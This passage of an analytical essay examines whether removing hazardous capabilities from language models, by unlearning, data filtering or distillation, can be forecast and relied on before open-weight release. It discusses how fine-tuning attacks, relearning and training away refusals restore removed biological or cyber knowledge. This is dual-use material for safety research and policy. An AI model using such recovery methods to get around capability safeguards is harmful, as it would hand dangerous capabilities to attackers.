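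Distillation gives a developer another option after a model has learned an unwanted capability. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a teacher that had never seen the unwanted data, which was Korean text in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. They trained two students to copy it, one that already had the unwanted capability and one with random initial weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher, but when fine-tuned, the first relearned the capability quickly, while the second took about as long as the teacher. Because their outputs were so similar, the difference must have come from the first student's original weights.

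In practice, the teacher would be a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. Students with random weights still resisted relearning much better than their teachers, sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, and at α = 1 only noise is left. Distillation then repairs the damage. Higher values of α made the capability harder to relearn but increased the compute needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the compute.

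The results on real hazardous knowledge were weaker. With Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. The student also inherits any flaws in the teacher's outputs, so if unlearning can't suppress a capability cleanly, distillation won't fix the problem.

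Masking and distillation let a developer choose how removable a capability will be, instead of only predicting it. Masking requires naming the subject before pretraining, while distillation requires much of the compute of a second training run. Neither solves entanglement. Roland and colleagues warn that if an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method.

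### Fitting a trend to small models

To forecast how a method will work on a large model, a developer can train a series of small ones, measure the same outcome on each and fit a curve. The usual choice is a power law,

cost = a · Nᵇ

where N is the number of weights and b shows how quickly the cost of recovery rises with size. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. Before trusting the line, the developer should fit it without the largest model and check whether it predicts that model's result.

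Maiwald and colleagues' figures allow such a check. Recovering the viral capability took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights and 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million. At the midpoints of these ranges, the compute needed rose about 12-fold while the size rose 4.3-fold, so b is log 12 / log 4.3, or about 1.7. The next model is 4.6 times larger, so the predicted compute is about 60 exaFLOPs, or $200. Recovery actually took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. Even the lowest prediction the two ranges allow is about 42, so a developer extrapolating from the small models would have expected too much protection.

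The cost depends on the number of tokens needed and the compute per token. The published costs imply that the number of tokens roughly tripled between 150 million and 650 million weights. It may not have risen between 650 million and 3 billion, since the ranges overlap. A line fitted to the two larger models has a slope of only about 0.94. At 300 billion weights, a hundred times the largest model tested, that slope gives a recovery cost of about $5,000, while the steeper slope gives about $150,000. Three sizes with one training run each are too few to tell which estimate is closer, and neither includes the cost of obtaining the data.

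A developer also has to choose what to measure. All three studies that compared several model sizes found that filtering produces a wider gap in larger models, but they report relearning differently.

| Study | Range of sizes | Pretraining data | Relearning as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grows with size | Takes a smaller share of pretraining compute |
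| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Grows with size | A fixed amount of text restores less |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Same for every size | Takes more compute and a larger share of pretraining tokens |

Maiwald and colleagues describe their result as contrary to Rathi and Radford's, but the two may be compatible. If every model needed the same number of tokens to relearn a subject, that number would be a smaller share of pretraining for larger models when the pretraining data grow with model size, and a constant share when the data stay fixed. Roland and colleagues' trend has a similar complication, because they fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens per subject. Based on their training recipe, that is about a fifth of the text on the subject that the smallest unfiltered model was trained on, but only about a five-hundredth for the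 largest. Larger models would therefore look more resistant even if nothing else had changed. A developer worried about a particular attacker should fix the attacker's budget in dollars and documents, then measure how much capability the attacker can recover at each model size.

Small models may also lack the capability. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP, and in UNLamb only the largest model had learned the rare facts well enough for a comparison. Researchers therefore measure how well small models predict text on the subject, but they don't know how this relates to how much dangerous help a large model could give.

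### Whether unlearning gets harder with size

The evidence on how model size affects unlearning appears to conflict. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU, then had them unlearn a tenth of the examples. Before unlearning, larger models reproduced the answers better, with each doubling in size raising the score by about 20% on the original questions and 8% on reworded ones. After unlearning, larger models seemed to have an advantage, since scores for the forgotten answers were similar at every size and larger models kept more of their other abilities.

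Krishnan and colleagues, by contrast, found that facts survived better in larger models, but they used milder unlearning settings for those models. Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of fact removed, because they targeted facts learned in pretraining, which have generally been harder to remove than fine-tuned facts such as TOFU's.

The stopping rule may explain more. Margin self-correction lowers the score of each token to be forgotten until it is no longer clearly higher than the scores of the most likely alternatives, and stops once this is true of enough tokens. Models of every size therefore stop at about the same level of forgetting. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because SimNPO gave the same pattern without it. But both results are based on the models' answers to prompts, and Di Gennaro and colleagues did not retrain the models to see whether larger ones recovered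 faster.

Rathi and Radford ran that test on medical knowledge learned in pretraining. As models grew, the share of pretraining compute needed to undo RMU fell faster than the share needed to undo filtering, so unlearning became less robust relative to filtering. Unlearning could therefore suppress a capability about equally well at every model size, yet be easier to reverse in larger models. A developer who extrapolated only from suppression would then conclude that larger models are safe to treat, even though the treatment is easiest to reverse in them.

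### The missing scaling evidence

O'Brien and colleagues studied only one model size and leave scaling trends to future work. Roland and colleagues studied the longest series of text models, but it ends at 5 billion weights, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. One score jumps at the largest size, which they attribute to an interaction between model size and their method's settings. They have not checked whether the trend continues in models as large as the leading ones, or whether later training to follow instructions would preserve the separation between modules.

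The effect of filtering errors should be measured separately as models grow. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn more from the few documents a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence from deliberately corrupted data that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter with a fixed error rate would become less adequate as datasets expand. The widening gaps in the three studies suggest that this has not yet outweighed the benefits of filtering, but none of the studies tested models with more than 5 billion weights.

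Nobody has measured how much supplied information helps filtered models of different sizes. A larger filtered model might make better use of a search result, or work out a missing fact from related ones, even if its score without help stays low. The most useful next experiment would train models of four or five sizes on data with one subject filtered out, then give every model the same documents on that subject, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data. The researchers would write down their predictions for the largest model before training it.

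## Whether a safety plan can rest on a forecast

### Plans that depend on removal

The more a safety plan relies on removal, the more accurate the forecast has to be. For models that people use through a website or a programming interface, removal is usually one of several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the practices of the leading developers that belong to this industry body. It advises developers to combine data filtering with other safeguards, and it classes unlearning as exploratory because a modest amount of fine-tuning may reverse it. Developers "currently rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. The 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also relied mainly on refusals, monitoring and control over access. If removal fails in such a system, the other safeguards remain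 and the developer can add more.

None of this holds once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them can switch off external filters and train away refusals, and the developer can't recall the model. The developer must then rely mainly on the model never having learned a harmful capability. For this reason, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, regard control of the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models.

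Biological models provide the clearest examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Maiwald and colleagues report that the filter's resistance to tampering was still untested in such models, so the developers were in effect forecasting that it would last. Maiwald and colleagues' own filtered protein models then recovered the missing capability for less than $80 of computing.

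Developers of open language models have relied less on removal. OpenAI reported filtering the training data of its gpt-oss models, but O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no developer who reported such filtering had described the method, the amount of text removed or the measured effect. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it, by training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk.

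Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a similar reason for publishing the company's Inkling models. After testers had trained away the refusals, the models were no more capable on dangerous tasks than models people could already download. The company calls the removal of dangerous knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution". Comparison with existing models is a reasonable basis for these releases, but a developer whose model is more capable than any already published cannot use it. That developer would have to rely on removing the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

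DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, treats removing dangerous capabilities as a fallback. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy summary the company published on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek would compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading hosted ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model matched the leading hosted ones in any of these areas, DeepSeek would publish the weights only after documenting a safety margin. If the remaining risk was unacceptable, it could pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

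Removal would then begin only after the model had been trained, so without a new pretraining run the company would have to use unlearning, which attackers have reversed far more easily than filtering. It is also unclear whether the policy still stands, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

### The argument for relying on a forecast

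A developer who commits to a plan because a forecast says that removal will work is relying on five premises:

1. The developer can specify the dangerous capability.
2. The developer can measure removal difficulty in the sense the plan needs.
3. A predictor is available before the decision.
4. The predictor works for the new model, subject and removal method.
5. The developer knows how often the predictor is wrong and can tolerate the errors.

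The premises are not equally doubtful, and some plans need weaker versions of them than others.

### Specifying the capability

This premise is most plausible in biology. Thinking Machines suggests that a meaningful share of dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents rather than by general reasoning. A developer can try to identify those documents. The protein experiments offer some support. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, a model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families.

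A broad label such as "viral capability" can hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model tested, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results on viral mutations by 0.124 on average. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who had promised to remove "viral capability" could therefore have reported success while hardly changing what the model could do with influenza. The unfiltered model may have had little ability with influenza to begin with, but in that case the filter didn't make it safe.

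The remedy is to name narrower targets and test each one. That is practical for viruses, which biologists have already classified, but much less so for skills such as manipulation, because nobody has a list of the documents that teach a model to manipulate people. Published filtering experiments on real hazards mostly concern chemical and biological knowledge, only one of DeepSeek's four areas.

### Measuring the right kind of difficulty

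The safety of publishing a model's weights depends on how easily someone could restore the removed capability. Most difficulty scores computed before removal predict something else, such as whether the model will stop giving the answers. Relearning tests measure how easily the capability can be restored, and can report the result as the money and number of documents needed.

A relearning test, however, measures only how much effort it takes to restore a capability with the attacks that the testers tried. An ordinary test would have missed the rescaling trick that Rosati and colleagues used to speed up relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues consider it an open problem to certify that a capability is absent rather than just not appearing. Even an exact measurement would cover only the effort needed to restore a test score, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates scores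 like theirs into biological risk.

Developers can compensate by giving testers an advantage. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give evaluation teams at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, which makes the estimates conservative. This works well for a hosted model, because testers can alter the weights and attackers can't. If the weights are public, testers lose this advantage, and attackers have years to find a better method. The developer can add a safety margin, but the evidence doesn't show how large it should be.

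### Having the forecast in time

Some predictors are available very early. A developer can count how often a fact appears in the data, compare the texts to remove with the texts to keep, or train small models before choosing a filter. Most of the predictors that researchers have tested against recovery are available only later. J-Access and the depth score, for example, need a treated model and a retrained reference.

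This objection is less serious if the developer postpones the irreversible decision to publish the weights until the model exists and can be attacked directly. A wrong forecast before pretraining may then waste a training run, which is expensive but doesn't endanger the public. Safety depends on the forecast only if the developer has given up the alternatives in advance, for instance by promising customers the weights or never building the safeguards that a hosted model would need.

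Forecasts can also help developers schedule safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some organisations use risk forecasts this way because some safeguards take much longer to build than others. A developer could likewise treat a forecast that a capability will be hard to remove as a reason to start on other protections early. If the forecast was wrong, the developer would only have done some unnecessary work.

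### Carrying over to a new model

The best evidence for this premise comes from filtering. In all three studies that compared several model sizes, filtering produced a wider gap in larger models, so a developer has some reason to expect the same at the next size up.

The amount of training needed for recovery has been harder to predict. Maiwald and colleagues initially thought that larger models might recover from fewer tokens, since larger models learn more from each example. Their larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and they needed more tokens overall. Relying on that initial expectation or fitting a power law to the two middle sizes would each have been sensible, but the first would have underestimated the protection and the second would have overestimated it.

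A developer can make the premise easier to satisfy by forecasting only one step ahead and keeping the subject and filter the same. This is a good approach for filtering, although the full-size model will usually go through later training that the trial models skipped. It is weaker for unlearning, because which facts leak depends on the method, and the order of training can change the result.

### Knowing the error rate

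The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of remaining risk. These combine data on the effort needed to bypass a safeguard with experts' estimates of attackers' resources and persistence, then vary the inputs to find which most affect the result. A forecast of whether a capability can be removed could be one of the inputs if it came with an error rate.

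No predictor has a known error rate for whole capabilities, and establishing one would take many trials. If a predictor correctly flagged 14 resistant capabilities in a row, a developer could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in five, because one with that miss rate would have only a 4% chance of such a run. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 50 would take about 150 in a row. WMDP, a benchmark used to test capability removal, covers only three subjects, far fewer than either test would need.

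Developers could build a record faster by using narrow topics, much as Su and colleagues drew 100 small forget sets from Wikipedia. But the resulting error rate would apply to narrow topics, and using it for a topic as broad as hacking would require a further assumption. The acceptable error rate is also unsettled. Thinking Machines lists how uncertainty affects its decisions among its open questions, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

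### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer wants to remove 20 dangerous capabilities from a model before publishing its weights. Five will resist removal, but the developer doesn't know which. A predictor correctly identifies 80% of the resistant capabilities (its sensitivity) and 80% of the removable ones (its specificity). These numbers are invented.

| | Will resist | Can be removed | Total |
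|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor says "resistant" | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Predictor says "removable" | 1 | 12 | 13 |

The developer handles the seven flagged capabilities another way, such as leaving the relevant text out of the training data, and relies on unlearning for the other 13. Each of those has about a 1 in 13 chance of resisting. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 13 removals work is (12/13)¹³, or about 35%. For 13 capabilities picked at random, it would be about 2%. The predictor is very informative, but a plan that needs all 13 removals to work is still more likely to fail than succeed.

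The answer changes a good deal if the plan can survive a failure.

| What the plan needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All 13 removals work | 35% |
| At least 12 work | 74% |
| At least 11 work | 93% |
| Every failure is caught before release by a test that detects 90% of them | 90% |

A safety plan can tolerate failing to remove one or two of the 13 capabilities if an attacker needs several of them together. If each is dangerous by itself, the developer has to remove all 13.

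In the last row, the developer attacks the treated model and keeps the weights private if any capability comes back. The developer could still offer the model through a hosted service that lets customers fine-tune it. Thinking Machines runs such a service and points out that the provider can monitor users and withdraw access. But the developer would find at least one failure about 61% of the time, so this fallback is real only if the company is willing to keep the weights private that often.

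The predictor would have to be much better for the plan to be reliable. The plan works only if the predictor flags all five resistant capabilities, so a 90% chance of success requires about a 98% chance of flagging each one. By the earlier calculation, establishing that rate would require testing the predictor on about 150 resistant capabilities.

The result also depends on how common resistance is. If 15 of the 20 capabilities resist removal, the same predictor will, on average, label seven as removable, three of which will resist. The chance that all seven removals work is then about 2%. This may be the more realistic case for unlearning followed by open release, because Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks quickly restored hazardous knowledge.

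It is also doubtful that the removals would succeed or fail independently. J-Access tentatively suggests that unlearning mostly blocks a route that many facts share. If so, the 13 removals might all succeed or all fail together. With a 1 in 13 risk of failure, the plan would then succeed 92% of the time, but a failure would bring back every capability. A plan that needed only most of the removals to succeed would be no safer than one that needed them all.

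### An assessment in stages

A developer could make a series of forecasts rather than rely on one, and check each against the next stage of development. The table shows one way to do this.

| Stage | What the developer does | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing the data | Names each target, the attacker's budget and the most recovery it will accept; estimates what a filter would miss and what wanted text it would discard | No identifiable body of text teaches the capability, or the filter discards too much |
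| Small trial models | Trains several sizes with and without the filter, attacks each with the same budget, and predicts the result for the largest before training it | The prediction is badly wrong, or recovery fits within the attacker's budget |
| Checkpoints of the full-size model | Tests the target capability and fine-tunes copies of the model | The capability is stronger than the trial models predicted |
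| Before release | Has inside and outside testers fine-tune the finished model and supply it with relevant documents | Recovery exceeds the limit, in which case the weights stay private |

Researchers have tried parts of the first stage. In its filtering experiments, Anthropic scored each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, which it could adjust to trade safety against usefulness. A developer could choose the threshold using small models. Estimating what the filter misses would be harder, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that filtering depends on finding almost every document that contributes to the capability. If filtering fails, the developer has to retrain the model on a different corpus.

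Several teams have trained and attacked a series of small models, but none has published a prediction for a model as large as the leading ones and then trained that model to check it. Extrapolating from small models to large ones, the step that matters most for forecasting, is therefore untested.

Checkpoints are the least studied stage. Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered protein models at several points in pretraining, and the performance gap on viral proteins kept growing until the end. Measuring the gap at an early checkpoint would therefore underestimate the filter's final effect. A developer who compared that checkpoint with fully trained small models might abandon a filter that was working, so the comparison should be with trial models at the same point in training.

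Developers have the most experience with tests before release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines fine-tuned their own models to look for dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek's policy calls for testing every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. Testing without those filters shows what the published weights can do unmodified, while fine-tuning gives a better idea of what someone could modify them to do. But if these tests find little danger, they don't show that removal was the reason. Showing that would require comparing the model with a version trained on unfiltered data, which at full size means a second pretraining run. It is more practical to use the trial models to measure the effect of filtering the data.

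The limits in the last column are useful only if the developer sets them before seeing the results. Thinking Machines plans to publish stop conditions but has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage of access to the next.

### Whether removal should be a main safeguard

Some researchers would reject any plan that depends mainly on removal, however good the forecast. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that no single kind of control is enough, and that developers should combine control of the data, changes to the weights and safeguards around the finished system. The *Open Problems* paper warns that a model may also reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless parts. Siddiqui and colleagues think safeguards around the system are best suited to that problem, but developers give up those safeguards when they release a model openly.

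They also discuss a more radical objection, which they call the "Futility of Removal". On this view, knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove the hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. They reply that even imperfect removal increases the resources an attack requires. It may not stop an attacker with unlimited resources who has the weights and the training data, but most realistic attackers have limited resources.

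The reply is sound where the material needed for recovery is scarce, but weak for the protein models, whose missing data are mostly public. Open release creates a further problem, because one person who recovers the capability can publish the restored weights for everyone else. Hosted models don't have this problem, and partial removal can still be valuable for them, since a user who gets past the filters with a jailbreak can extract less.

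For open models, the cost argument therefore depends heavily on who can obtain the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to it. Encouragingly, their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well, and did not readily pick up the ability from other viruses. Restricting access can't undo the release of sequences already public, but restricting data that laboratories have yet to publish might preserve the effect of a filter.
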